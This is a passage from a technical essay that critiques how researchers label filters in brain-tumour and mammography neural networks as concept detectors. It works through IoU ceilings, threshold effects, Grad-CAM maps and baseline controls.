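If a slice has 1,000 tumour pixels, of which 400 are tumour core and 600 are edema, a perfect whole-tumour filter marks exactly those 1,000. Its IoU for whole tumour is 1,000/1,000, or 1.0. The filter and the edema label overlap on 600 of the 1,000 pixels that either one covers, so the IoU for edema is 0.6. For tumour core, the overlap is 400 out of 1,000, so the IoU is 0.4. The next table adds a perfect edema filter and a perfect core filter.

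| The filter marks exactly | IoU for whole tumour | IoU for edema | IoU for tumour core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Edema | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Tumour core | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |

With a cut-off of 0.04, the whole-tumour filter passes as a detector of all three regions, and the edema and core filters each pass for two, so three filters get seven detector labels. Raising the cut-off doesn't solve the problem, because the whole-tumour filter would still pass for edema at 0.5.

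Bau and colleagues avoid the extra labels by keeping only the concept with the highest IoU. Under the rule that Natekar and colleagues give, a filter is a detector of every concept for which the IoU reaches *c*.

Keeping the highest score gives the right answer for all three perfect filters, but real filters are imperfect. Chen (2018) notes that some tumour tissues are much larger than others, such as edema compared with the necrotic core. Suppose edema makes up 900 of the 1,000 tumour pixels. A perfect filter for either edema or whole tumour then scores 0.9 for the other, and a few misplaced pixels at the edges could swap their labels. The two labels are also harder to tell apart in a dataset whose patients have large areas of edema than in one whose patients have large cores.

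A simple solution is to measure what percentage of the edema and what percentage of the tumour core a filter covers, since those two regions don't overlap. A perfect whole-tumour filter covers all of both, while a perfect edema filter covers all of the edema and none of the core, however large the edema is. These two percentages, together with the share of the filter's active pixels that fall outside the tumour, describe the filter much better than one IoU and one name. They would also be the natural way to support the claim that the ResUnet has separate filters for edema and for the whole tumour.

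### Why a match near the output is expected

If a filter really does match the whole tumour and nothing else, how much the match reveals about the network depends on the filter's layer. Training pushes filters in the last layers towards the tumour masks fairly directly.

In a simple network with one output region, the last step computes a weighted sum of the final layer's activations at each pixel and turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

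*p* = σ(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*)

Here *a*ₖ is the activation of filter *k* at that pixel, *w*ₖ is its weight, *b* is a constant, and σ is the function that squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Let *y* be 1 if the expert's mask includes the pixel and 0 if it doesn't. With cross-entropy, a common way of measuring a network's error, the rate at which the error *E* changes with the activation is

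∂*E*/∂*a*ₖ = *w*ₖ(*p* − *y*).

Training lowers the error, so it tends to raise a filter's activation where the rate is negative and lower it where the rate is positive. Suppose a filter has a weight of 0.5. At a tumour pixel where the network outputs 0.3, the rate is 0.5 × (0.3 − 1) = −0.35. At a healthy pixel where the network outputs 0.2, it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Training therefore pushes the filter's activation up inside the tumour and down outside it, as it should for a tumour detector. If the weight is negative, training pushes the activation down inside the tumour and up outside it.

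This doesn't guarantee that any single filter will match the mask. Training changes the activations only through the weights, which are the same at every location. Different filters can also cover different parts of a tumour, such as the rim and the centre. But if a network segments well, it would be odd for its last layers to contain no filters whose activations resemble the target. Finding a whole-tumour filter there therefore adds little to what the network's Dice score already shows.

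The same reasoning applies when a network has no separate output for whole tumour. BioExp's ablation example has four output classes, presumably one for background and one for each of the three labels in the 2018 data. If so, the whole tumour is everything outside the background class, and training still rewards filters that separate it from the rest of the image.

#### Where the tumour appears in each network

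Natekar and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which gives some idea of where in a network tumour regions start to matter. For each filter in a layer, Grad-CAM calculates how much the average value of an output map, such as the one for edema, would change if the filter's activation at a given location rose slightly. The average of these changes over all locations is the filter's weight. Grad-CAM then multiplies each filter's activation map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets negative totals to zero. High values mark the places where the layer's filters together most support that output.

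In the DenseUnet and the ResUnet, these maps concentrate on the tumour within the first few layers. In the SimUnet, they do so only in the last few layers, and its middle layers show almost no information about location. In all three networks, the necrotic and enhancing regions often become distinct only in the last few layers.

Natekar and colleagues interpret the sequence as a top-down strategy, in which a network responds first to the brain, then to the tumour area, and finally to the tumour's parts. They compare this to the psychological finding that people tend to perceive the overall shape of a scene before its details. A simpler explanation for the last part of the sequence is that the final layers compute the detailed segmentation, so their maps would resemble it in any network that segments well, whatever the earlier layers do.

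The early result in the DenseUnet and the ResUnet is more interesting, because the training targets influence early layers less directly. Natekar and colleagues suggest that skip and residual connections help these layers learn where things are. That is plausible, but it weakens the case for treating an early match as independent of the targets. In a typical U-Net, a skip connection puts the first encoder stage only a few layers from the output, so a filter there can be close to both the scan and the target.

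This applies to the supplement's DenseUnet layer, which is in the first encoding block. The SimUnet has no such shortcut, so an early SimUnet filter that matched the tumour would be stronger evidence. The Grad-CAM maps suggest that such filters may be rare, but each map combines all the filters in a layer and could miss a single good one.

#### Early filters and brightness

An early match is still more informative than a late one, but it must be compared with the scan itself. Filters in the first layers draw on small patches, so they mostly respond to local brightness, edges and texture. Because the whole tumour is bright on FLAIR, a filter that responds only to brightness could match it. In *Explainable hybrid vision transformers and convolutional network for multimodal glioma segmentation*, Zeineldin, Karar and colleagues (2024) gave a later tumour network one MRI sequence at a time and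 made Grad-CAM maps of its output. They found that the network relied on FLAIR for edema and the whole tumour, and mainly on T1Gd and T2 for the tumour core.

An early filter could therefore match the whole tumour by copying the FLAIR scan. A researcher could check this by treating the scan as a filter's activation map, applying the same threshold and clean-up, and calculating its IoU. If the scan scores as well as the filter, the network has done little to find the tumour by that layer.

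Early and late layers are also hard to compare when their activation maps differ in size, since coarse maps can't follow an outline closely. *WHO 2016 subtyping and automated segmentation of glioma using multi-task deep learning* (2020) avoids this by showing filters from the fourth and nineteenth convolutional layers of a 3D tumour network, where the maps are the same size (49 × 61 × 51). In one high-grade tumour, some filters in the later layer seem to focus on the necrotic part. Because the resolution is the same, scoring both layers against the same masks would show how much the match improves with depth.

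#### Following the network's mistakes

We can also learn more from a match by looking at scans the network gets wrong. Suppose the expert's mask and the network's output each have 1,000 pixels but share only 800. Their IoU is 800/1,200, or 0.67. Two filters could then score as follows.

| Filter | IoU with the expert's mask | IoU with the network's output |
|---|---|---|
| Marks exactly what the expert marked | 1.0 | 0.67 |
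| Marks exactly what the network marked | 0.67 | 1.0 |

Natekar and colleagues compared filters only with the expert's mask, so the filter that best matches that mask would look better. But the network's output on this scan evidently doesn't follow that filter, because the output is wrong in places where the filter is right. The filter with the same errors as the output is a better candidate for one the network relies on.

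This is again expected in the last layers, because their filters produce the output. In an early layer, it would suggest that the mistake began there. The three networks make enough errors for this comparison, especially on enhancing tumour, where even the DenseUnet's Dice is below 0.7. The comparison can't prove that a filter caused a mistake, but it could distinguish filters that merely find the tumour from filters whose behaviour varies with the network's decisions.

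### Did the networks have to learn such filters?

Natekar and colleagues call their findings "not unexpected" but "not trivial either", because a network could segment the tumour without having separate filters for separate concepts. It could instead spread the information over many filters in a form that people can't interpret.

Research on photographs supports them on this point. The rotation test on AlexNet removed most of the unique detectors without changing the output, so a network doesn't need to represent concepts in single filters to be accurate. Trained networks also contain filters that respond to unrelated things. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) show one in a ResNet-50 classifier that responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. They split it into two new filters, one that responds mainly to the clocks and one mainly to the cauliflowers.

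But filters that match tumour regions can be likely even if they aren't inevitable, because training pushes a tumour network's last layers towards the masks it receives. The classifiers in those studies never received masks of the objects that their filters matched. The argument that modularity wasn't inevitable is therefore strongest for filters far from the output and for implicit concepts, and weakest for whole-tumour filters in the final layers.

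Rotating the layers of a tumour network would help to test this, but Natekar and colleagues didn't do it. Suppose one late filter's activation, *a*, is 10 in the tumour and 1 elsewhere, and another's, *b*, is 8 in the tumour and 2 elsewhere. The mixture 0.6*a* + 0.8*b* is then 12.4 in the tumour and 2.2 elsewhere, so it still detects the tumour well. If most filters in a late layer behave like these two, many random mixtures will also match the tumour, and the name "tumour detector" would describe the layer more than any particular filter. If the matches mostly disappeared, as they did in AlexNet, that would be evidence for specialised filters.

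The 2020 study also draws a comparison with the human brain. It cites an area that responds specifically to faces, and experiments with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses magnetic pulses to interfere briefly with part of the brain. Those experiments are persuasive because they change an area's activity and then measure the effect on perception. The equivalent in a network is ablation. BioExp includes a tool that switches off filters and measures the effect on Dice, but the study reports no ablation results, so its comparison lacks this kind of evidence.

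Later reviews have repeated the finding without this qualification. Munroe and colleagues write that the results show "modularity in the inference process" that people can understand. *The clinical implications and interpretability of computational medical imaging (radiomics)* repeats that filters learned both explicit and implicit concepts. The published overlaps support the view that some filters resemble the tumour regions on the slices shown, but a claim about the inference process is stronger, because it requires the network to use those filters when it draws the mask.

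## Filters that seem to match untaught tissue types and boundaries

Natekar and colleagues report implicit concepts that include white and grey matter, the whole brain and the tumour boundary. If a network separates white from grey matter without labels for them, this suggests that anatomy helps it find tumours.

Natekar and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, feeding the maps from these filters back into the network as extra inputs. This would supply anatomical information that nobody had to draw by hand.

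Two of the three concepts, though, are implicit in the labels or the preparation of the scans. In the BraTS scans, everything outside the brain is set to zero, so a filter that responds to any non-zero input will mark the whole brain. The tumour boundary follows from the tumour masks, which mark every pixel as inside or outside the tumour. White and grey matter are the most interesting case, because neither the labels nor the preparation of the scans separates them.

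### Matches judged by eye

Natekar and colleagues judged these matches "by visual inspection", without an IoU. In their ResUnet example, the filter's mask covers the "white and gray matter region". Because these two tissues make up nearly all of the healthy brain, the mask could also fit "healthy tissue" or "everything except fluid and tumour". Without IoU scores for these descriptions, readers can't tell which fits best.

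The mask is also surprisingly large for the stated threshold. A BraTS slice has 240 × 240 = 57,600 pixels, so a filter that is active on 1% of them marks about 576 per slice on average. A slice through the middle of the brain contains well over 10,000 pixels of white and grey matter. To cover them all on one slice, a filter's mask would have to be nearly empty on many others, and the filter would then be a poor detector of either tissue. The published masks may instead come from a rule like BioExp's, which can mark far more pixels when most of a filter's values are zero.

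The reviews that repeat the finding don't mention that the researchers judged these matches by eye. Munroe and colleagues list grey and white matter alongside edema. *The clinical implications and interpretability of computational medical imaging (radiomics)* reports that filters learned "the distinctions between white and gray matter", although a filter that covers both tissues doesn't distinguish them.

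### Concept graphs

Kori, Natekar and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging using Concept Graphs*, looked for concepts in groups of filters. Their network is a U-Net with residual connections. It has the same Dice scores as the ResUnet in the other 2020 study for whole tumour (0.788) and enhancing tumour (0.649). The two papers' scores for tumour core are 0.743 and 0.734, and the difference looks like a misprint in one of them. Both studies probably used the same network, so this one is not an independent replication.

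The method first groups the filters in a layer by their weights, without using any images. It averages each filter's weights over all its inputs to get one small grid, then adds information about positions in the grid. It clusters filters whose grids are similar.

Averaging the weights can group very different filters together. Suppose one filter adds its first input and subtracts its second, while another does the reverse. Both sets of weights average to zero, so the clustering program can't distinguish the two filters, although one has high output exactly where the other has low output.

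The clusters are also loose. Kori and colleagues measured them with the silhouette score, which for one filter is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the filter's average distance from the others in its cluster and *b* is its average distance from the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means that the clusters are tight and far apart, and 0 means that the filter is on the border between two. The average was 0.241, so a typical filter is only about a quarter closer to its own cluster than to the next one. The researchers call the clusters "weak but significant" but don't report a significance test.

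To name a cluster, they switched off the other filters in its layer, averaged the remaining activation maps, and used a variant of Grad-CAM to show which parts of the image contributed to that average. They then described the resulting heat maps using a brain atlas.

| Layer | Descriptions of the clusters |
|---|---|
| 3 | Concave edges; linear edges; no visible region |
| 5 | Interior key points |
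| 13 | Left brain boundary; left brain boundary with tumour core |
| 15 | Anterior tumour boundary; tumour core boundary |
| 17 | Lateral brain boundary and tumour core boundary |
| 19 | Whole tumour boundary |
| 21 | Tumour core; diffuse tumour core |

These descriptions are no better measured than that of the white matter filter, because the study doesn't compare the heat maps with masks. The researchers did check whether the maps depend on the weights. When they replaced a cluster's weights with random ones that had the same average and spread at each grid position, the heat maps still looked much the same. But the maps changed from one draw to the next when the random weights came from the whole layer's range.

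This makes it unlikely that an arbitrary set of weights would produce the same result. But it doesn't show that "tumour boundary" is the right name, because random variations on a group of edge filters are mostly still edge filters.

#### Links between clusters

The "graph" in the method's name links clusters in different layers. To test a link, the program switches off all but one cluster in the earlier layer and records the activations in the later layer. It then repeats the run with all but one cluster in the later layer switched off as well. If the two sets of activations share enough information, the program links the two clusters.

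One chain of links leading to the enhancing tumour passes through clusters described as concave edges, white matter, tumour boundary, lateral brain boundary and inferior tumour boundary. This chain is stronger evidence than a heat map alone, because the researchers changed the network and measured the effect. But they measured it in the middle of the network, so we don't know whether removing the "white matter" cluster would change the tumour mask.

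#### What the radiologist said

Kori and colleagues showed the chain to one radiologist, who thought its progression from large structures to small ones resembled a radiologist's reasoning. The radiologist also said that marking the tumour boundary helps surgeons spare healthy tissue.

However, the radiologist added that a specialist sees a glioma on FLAIR immediately, and that this perception generally can't be broken down into such steps. This weakens the comparison with human reasoning. The study also doesn't describe a blind test in which the radiologist named the heat maps without seeing the researchers' descriptions.

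The researchers applied the same method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The network was trained on overall severity grades, without labels for individual signs of disease. An ophthalmologist identified several such signs in the heat maps, including haemorrhages, laser scars and fatty deposits called hard exudates. However, the captions describe some clusters only as yellow spots that may be hard exudates. A filter for yellow spots and a filter for exudates would look the same on most of these photographs.

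### White and grey matter in TransXAI

TransXAI, a tumour network by Zeineldin and colleagues, combines a U-Net with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image. They show a heat map from the first encoder block that seems to separate white from grey matter, and maps of non-tumour boundaries from the third and fourth decoder blocks. An earlier paper from the same group, *Explainability of deep neural networks for MRI analysis of brain tumors*, shows a similar map of grey and white matter from layer 3 of a 3D network. Neither paper scores these maps against tissue masks.

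Both papers use Grad-CAM to make the maps, and the formula they give for it adds up all the filters in a layer. Yet they attribute some of the maps to individual filters or neurons. A layer's combined map can resemble white matter even if no single filter's map does.

The TransXAI map comes from the first encoder block, which has two successive 3 × 3 convolutions. Each value after the second convolution depends on 3 × 3 values from the first, and therefore on 5 × 5 pixels of the scan, a square of tissue 5 mm on a side. A patch that small shows how bright the tissue is on each of the four MRI sequences and a little of its texture, but not where in the brain it is. If this block separates white from grey matter, it must do so from local brightness and texture.

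Zeineldin and colleagues also interviewed two neurosurgery experts, with ten and seven years of experience, who found the heat maps helpful and thought the network's sequence of steps resembled clinical practice. The interviews are evidence about how clinicians receive the maps, but they don't test whether the maps match white matter.

### Brightness and edges as an explanation

MRI scans already separate the tissues by brightness, so a filter can match white matter without the network having learned any anatomy. A 3 × 3 filter that takes all four sequences as input has 36 weights. If the central T1 weight is 1 and the other 35 are zero, the filter's activation map is a copy of the T1 scan.

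Suppose fluid has a brightness of 20 on this scan, grey matter 60 and white matter 90. With a threshold of 75, the filter's mask covers the white matter. With a threshold of 40, it covers the grey matter too, and someone judging by eye would call the filter a detector of the "white and grey matter region".

Filters can seem to match tumour boundaries for a similar reason, because an edge filter responds to any large change in brightness. If the brain's surface has a value of 60 and the background is zero, the difference is 60. If edema is 120 on FLAIR and the tissue around it is 70, the difference at the tumour's edge is 50. A threshold of 40 then keeps the outlines of both the brain and the tumour. If a clean-up step removes the brain's outline, only the tumour's outline remains, and the filter looks like a tumour boundary detector.

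The descriptions that Kori and colleagues gave their clusters fit this explanation fairly well. One cluster marks both the brain boundary and the tumour core boundary, as a general edge filter would. Others mark only the left side of the brain or the front of the tumour, as a filter that responds to dark-to-bright changes in one direction would. Kori and colleagues also describe the early layers as responding to edges in particular directions. Munroe and colleagues cite a similar result from a network that classifies Alzheimer's disease, where the Grad-CAM maps of lower layers followed edges and junctions in the brain images.

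A filter that copies the T1 scan overlaps white matter, so the label isn't exactly false. But the overlap comes mostly from the scanner, which shows white matter as bright on T1, so it is little evidence of what the network learned. The label also fails where white matter isn't bright. Swelling, for instance, darkens white matter on T1, so a filter that copies T1 will leave out swollen white matter next to a tumour, which a filter that had learned where white matter is should still include.

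### Scoring raw scans and untrained networks

Scoring the raw scans and scoring an untrained network, the two controls suggested earlier for tumour regions, can also show how much of a match with white matter is due to training. The published accounts of these tumour networks do not report either control.

For white matter, a researcher should shrink all four MRI sequences to the size of the tested layer's maps, so that they lose the same detail, and then score them. The test should also include inverted copies of the scans, because a filter with negative weights responds to dark tissue. For boundaries, the equivalent baseline is a standard edge filter applied to each scan.

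The best filter also has more chances than the best scan to score well by accident, because a layer may have 64 filters, while four scans and their inverted copies make only eight candidates. Choosing the best of each on one set of patients and scoring them on another removes most of this advantage.

An untrained network's random filters also mix the four scans, and some of the mixtures will happen to be bright on white matter. Scoring every filter in several untrained networks gives a more reliable baseline than scoring one network.

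An invented example shows how to read the two controls together. The numbers are the best IoU with white matter on new patients.

| Raw scans | Untrained network | Trained network | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 | The scans alone explain the match |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.61 | Training made a filter that passes on the scan's contrast |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.80 | Training added information about the tissue |

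Only the last row would support the claim that the network learned something about white matter beyond what one scan shows directly. Even then, the filter might be combining brightness from several sequences, which can separate tissues better than any one sequence. A stricter baseline would be a simple formula that predicts white matter from a pixel's four brightness values.

Munroe and colleagues also describe a check that randomises the training labels. For a tumour network, this could mean training on other patients' masks. If filters that match white matter still appeared, learning to find tumours would not explain them.

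### Masks for white and grey matter

All of these comparisons need tissue masks, which BraTS doesn't provide. Automatic brain segmentation programs such as SynthSeg can produce them. SynthSeg was trained on synthetic scans with randomised brightness so that it would work on many kinds of MRI.

Some programs sort tissue largely by its brightness on T1, so their white matter mask will be close to a thresholded T1 scan. A filter that copies T1 would then score very well, and so would the raw scan, which is another reason to include the raw scan as a baseline. A program that relies less on one brightness pattern gives a fairer test.

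Most of these programs were built for brains without large tumours, and they are least reliable near the tumour. The tumour pushes tissue out of its usual position, and swelling can make white matter look like grey matter on T1. Researchers could exclude a margin around the tumour, such as 20 mm, or score only the opposite half of the brain, although a large tumour can distort that half too.

Leaving out the area near the tumour excludes swollen white matter, where a filter that detects anatomy and a filter that copies T1 should differ most. It is probably best to use automatic masks for most of the brain and have a neuroradiologist correct them near the tumour on a smaller set of scans. Having two neuroradiologists do this separately would also show how closely they agree there, which limits how precise any score can be.

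### Masks for a boundary

A boundary has no width, so it has to be drawn as a band of pixels before it can be scored with IoU. The band's width greatly affects the score.

Suppose a tumour is a circle with a radius of 20 pixels. A narrow band runs from 1 pixel inside its edge to 1 pixel outside, and a wide band runs from 3 pixels inside to 3 outside. The area of each band is π(*R*² − *r*²), where *R* is its outer radius and *r* is its inner radius.

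| The filter marks | IoU with the narrow band | IoU with the wide band |
|---|---|---|
| A ring 2 pixels wide, centred on the edge | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| The same ring, 2 pixels further out | 0 | 0.37 |
| The whole tumour | 0.09 | 0.21 |

With the narrow band, a shift of two pixels drops a perfect filter's score to zero. With the wide band, the shifted ring scores slightly higher than the centred one, because it is larger and still lies inside the band. A study should therefore state the width it used, and ideally report scores for several widths. The width should also suit the layer's resolution, since a map whose values each cover 8 × 8 pixels can't resolve a band two pixels wide.

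In the last row, a filter that fills in the whole tumour passes the 0.04 cut-off of Bau and colleagues as a boundary detector with either band. Readers also need its score for the whole tumour to see that "boundary" is the wrong label.

Researchers also need to check other sharp edges, such as the outlines of the ventricles and the brain's surface, because a general edge filter will mark them as well. A tumour boundary detector should respond much more strongly at the tumour's edge than at other edges with the same change in brightness.

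### Radiologists naming filters

Researchers can also study untaught concepts without masks, by asking experts what a filter responds to. *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (Wu, Peck and colleagues, 2018) did this for four networks that classify patches of breast X-rays as cancerous or not. Two breast radiologists and a medical physicist, all co-authors, looked at the patches that activated each filter most strongly and described what those patches had in common.

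The experts annotated 134 filters. Some seemed to respond to signs that radiologists look for, such as calcium deposits or masses with spiky edges, although the networks had never been given labels for these signs. Others matched ordinary anatomy, including the chest muscle and fatty tissue. The experts found no clear connection with cancer for some filters, and others responded to a mixture of masses and calcium deposits.

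*DeepMiner* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up study, looked at filters with more influence on the network's answer. The study trained a network to sort patches into normal, benign and malignant. The network's last convolutional layer has 2,048 filters, too many to annotate, so the researchers scored each filter on each patch by multiplying its highest activation by its weight for the chosen answer. They then kept the 20 filters that most often ranked as influential for each of the three answers. A radiologist and a medical physicist examined these 60 filters, and at least one of the two experts could name a medical feature for 45.

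This selection is better than picking attractive examples, but the score only approximates a filter's influence. The network averages each filter's map before applying the weight, whereas the score uses the map's highest value. If a map has 49 locations, a filter with a single value of 49 and zeros elsewhere averages 1, while a filter with a value of 5 everywhere averages 5. With equal weights, the second filter contributes five times as much to the answer, yet the first filter's score is nearly ten times as high.

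For each X-ray, Wu and colleagues then calculated how similar the names of the most influential filters were to the words in the radiologist's report. The average similarity was 0.627 for the most influential filter and 0.533 for the top eight.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score for names assigned to filters at random. All of the names are breast imaging terms, so even a wrong one may score fairly well. For example, "benign mass" and "malignant mass" share a word and appear in similar contexts, even though they mean very different things for a patient.

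The count of 45 includes filters that only one expert could name, and the study doesn't report how often the two experts agreed. Both saw mainly the strongest activations, as did the raters of network dissection's labels. For a tumour network, neuroradiologists should also see randomly chosen slices and the raw scans, and be able to answer "bright on FLAIR" as well as "edema".

### Image-and-text models naming filters

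*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025) replaced the experts with Mammo-CLIP, a model trained to match breast X-rays with the text of radiology reports. The method, adapted from CLIP-Dissect, first uses Mammo-CLIP to score how well each X-ray matches each of 763 words or phrases. It then records each filter's average activation on the same X-rays and labels the filter with the word or phrase whose scores best match those activations. For example, a filter that activates strongly on images that match "implant" and weakly on the rest is labeled "implant".

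The list has 369 phrases about mammography, compiled with radiologists, and 394 everyday words. A network trained on mammograms captured 298 of the 763, including 240 of the mammography phrases. It missed six phrases about architectural distortion, an important but subtle sign of cancer. Many of the phrases it missed describe things seen on ultrasound or MRI, which a network trained on mammograms should not have learned.

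But it also captured 58 everyday words, which suggests that the threshold was low. A phrase counted as captured if its similarity to a filter reached the layer's average.

#### Labels that no mammogram could show

The top five labels for one filter all contained the word "calcification", and a radiologist confirmed that three of them fitted the filter's top five images. A fourth, "secretory calcification", did not appear in those images. The fifth, "stable calcification", can't be judged from a single X-ray, because "stable" means unchanged since an earlier one. Salahuddin and colleagues suggest that the method sometimes matches a keyword rather than the whole phrase.

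Another filter seemed to detect breast implants. Four of its top five images showed implants, and four of its top five labels referred to them, including "peri-implant fluid", which mammograms don't show. The probe dataset had only 84 images, half of them with implants. A filter that ranked these images at random would have at least four implant images in its top five about 18% of the time, so in a layer with hundreds of filters, many would do so by chance. The labels add some support, but they come from the same 84 images.

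#### A model that labels itself

A more serious problem is that, in the study's main comparison, the two networks' filters were labelled in different ways. Salahuddin and colleagues report that the network trained on mammograms captured more mammography phrases than one trained on everyday photographs. The mammogram network was Mammo-CLIP's image encoder, so the same model produced both the activations and the labels. The other network's labels came from pairing it with a text model, apparently without training the pair to match images with text. The difference in results could therefore come from the labelling, the filters or both.

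In an additional experiment in the appendix, the researchers relabelled both networks using the general-purpose model CLIP, with 5,000 everyday photographs as probe images. This time the network trained on photographs captured more phrases of both kinds, including more about mammography, although the probe images included no mammograms. The number of medical phrases a network "captures" evidently depends heavily on the labelling model and the probe images.

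The experiments where Mammo-CLIP labelled retrained versions of its own image encoder are somewhat easier to compare, because the labelling model stayed the same. After further training to spot suspicious calcifications, the encoder's last layer captured seven new phrases about calcification shapes and lost three. But the researchers caution that this change may reflect the keyword "calcification" more than any finer distinction.

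Brain tissue would pose another difficulty for this method. The program reduces each activation map to one average and looks for differences between images, but almost every brain slice contains both white and grey matter. A filter that marked white matter perfectly would have a fairly high average on nearly all slices, so the program would have little to match except the amount of white matter in each one. The method is better suited to things that only some images contain, such as implants. Matching filters to tissue types and boundaries depends on where the filters activate, so masks are hard to avoid.

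## How thresholds, structure size and clean-up change the score

A filter's IoU depends on details of the procedure as well as on the filter, and some of these details change the score by a factor of ten. For example, the threshold used by Bau and colleagues lets a filter mark only 0.5% of all pixels. White and grey matter cover far more than that, so a filter in a tumour network that responded only to those tissues would probably not count as a detector under their rules, even if researchers had accurate masks for both tissues.

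### The highest possible score

Let *q* be the share of all pixels in the probe dataset where the filter is active, and *p* the share that shows the concept. The two masks can't have more pixels in common than the smaller one contains, and together they can't cover fewer pixels than the larger one does. Therefore

IoU ≤ min(*p*, *q*) / max(*p*, *q*).

A filter reaches this ceiling only when one of the two masks lies entirely inside the other.

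A BraTS scan has 240 × 240 × 155 voxels, or about 8.9 million (*Deep Learning with Mixed Supervision for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, 2018). A brain of 1.35 litres fills about 15% of the scan, so *p* = 0.15 is a reasonable illustrative value for white and grey matter together. With *q* = 0.005, a perfect tissue filter scores at most 0.005/0.15 = 0.033, which is below the 0.04 cut-off. With the 1% threshold of Natekar and colleagues (*q* = 0.01), the maximum score is 0.067 and the same filter passes.

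Very small structures have the opposite problem, because a filter can mark far more voxels than the structure covers. *Semi-supervised Learning using Denoising Autoencoders for Brain Lesion Detection and Segmentation* (2016) gives each region's share of the voxels in the 2015 BraTS data. In high-grade patients, edema covers 0.59%, enhancing tumour 0.35% and necrosis 0.29%. In low-grade patients, enhancing tumour covers only 0.0013%. A filter that is active on 0.5% of voxels marks almost 400 times as many voxels as this tumour region contains, so its IoU with the region can't exceed 0.003. At this threshold, only concepts that cover between 0.02% and 12.5% of the voxels can reach an IoU of 0.04.

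*p* also depends on how much background the images include. *MRI brain tumor segmentation and uncertainty estimation using 3D-UNet architectures* (Mora, 2020) reports that tumours make up 5–15% of brain tissue, while the 2015 shares for high-grade patients add up to only 1.24% of the whole volume. Cropping the scans to the brain raises that 1.24% to about 8%, but a 1% threshold still keeps only 1% of the remaining volume. The ceiling for whole tumour then drops from 0.81 to 0.12, even though the network, filter and patients are the same.

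### How the threshold picks the label

A hypothetical filter activates most strongly in enhancing tumour, progressively less in the rest of the tumour core, edema and healthy tissue, and not at all outside the brain. The table gives its IoU with four regions as the threshold loosens, using the shares for high-grade patients and 15% for the brain.

| Share of pixels above the threshold | Enhancing tumour | Tumour core | Whole tumour | Whole brain |
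|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5% | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| 4% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 15% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

If the program keeps only the best match, it labels this filter "enhancing tumour" at 0.25%, "tumour core" at 0.5%, "whole tumour" at 1% and 4%, and "whole brain" at 15%. The thresholds used by Bau and colleagues and by Natekar and colleagues would therefore give the same filter different labels. Every score in the table is also the highest possible for that threshold and region, because one mask always lies inside the other.

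The table suggests why Natekar and colleagues got their best Dice scores at a 1% threshold. A tumour covers close to that share of the scan, so the threshold suits a whole-tumour filter. It is much too strict for a tissue filter and somewhat too loose for a filter that detects only the enhancing region.

The ceiling also helps explain why labels became more general at looser thresholds, since colours and large regions cover many pixels. When Zhou and colleagues, who reported this pattern, tightened the threshold below 0.5%, they identified fewer objects.

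Size isn't the whole explanation, though. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) applied the same thresholds once from the top of a filter's activations and once from the bottom. The labels from the two ends differed in kind, so what a filter responds to seems to vary with how strongly it responds.

They also sorted the non-zero activations of 50 AlexNet filters into five ranges and gave each range its own label, which could combine several concepts. The average IoU was 0.25 for the lowest range and 0.06 for the highest. The lowest range probably covers many more pixels, which allows a higher IoU for large concepts, so its higher average doesn't show that weak activations are easier to interpret. In DenseNet161, however, two of the middle ranges scored highest, at 0.26.

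### Tissue masks that are too large for the threshold

Natekar and colleagues' white and grey matter masks look too large for a 1% threshold. At that threshold, a filter could mark 10,000 pixels of tissue on only about nine of an average patient's 155 slices. The clean-up can't have added the extra pixels, because it only makes a mask smaller.

One possible explanation, suggested by BioExp's code, is a looser setting, such as the 15% in its introductory example. That setting would let a mask of the whole tissue appear on about 75 of 500 slices.

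The other explanation is that BioExp counts values equal to the threshold as active. The extreme case is a filter that outputs zero everywhere on every slice. Its thresholds are also zero, so its mask covers the entire image. The clean-up keeps this mask as one large region. If the user supplies a region of interest, the code then restricts the mask to it. When that region is the outline of the brain, the mask has the exact shape of the brain, even though the filter responds to nothing. On a slice without a tumour, someone judging by eye could easily mistake it for a filter that detects white and grey matter.

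The 2020 study doesn't show that this happened, and its text doesn't mention separate thresholds for each location. Printing the raw activation map beside each mask would show whether the filter responds to tissue at all.

### The score that chance would give

If a filter's active pixels fall at random, a share *p* of them lands inside the concept. The masks then have *pq* of all pixels in common, and the expected score is approximately

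IoU = *pq* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*).

For brain tissue at a 1% threshold, the chance score is 0.0015/0.1585, or 0.009. The chance score can't exceed *q*, however large the concept is, so the 0.04 cut-off is at least eight times the chance score at a 0.5% threshold and at least four times at 1%. But at BioExp's example setting of 15%, a random mask passes the cut-off for any concept that covers more than about 5% of the image, and it scores 0.08 for brain tissue.

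This formula is too lenient for brain scans, because it assumes that random activations would also land in the empty background. Suppose the brain covers 15% of the volume and white matter covers 7%. If a filter's 1% of active pixels is scattered at random within the brain, 47% of them (7/15) fall in white matter, and the IoU is 0.47/(7 + 1 − 0.47) = 0.06. A filter that only distinguishes brain from background would therefore count as a white matter detector.

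A better baseline is the score of the filter's masks against another patient's concept masks. This keeps the size, clumping and usual position of both masks, but they no longer come from the same patient. The baseline should be low for tumours, which occur in different places, and fairly high for white matter, which is in roughly the same place in everyone. A filter would therefore need a higher score to beat the baseline for white matter.

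### Clean-up and tumour-free slices

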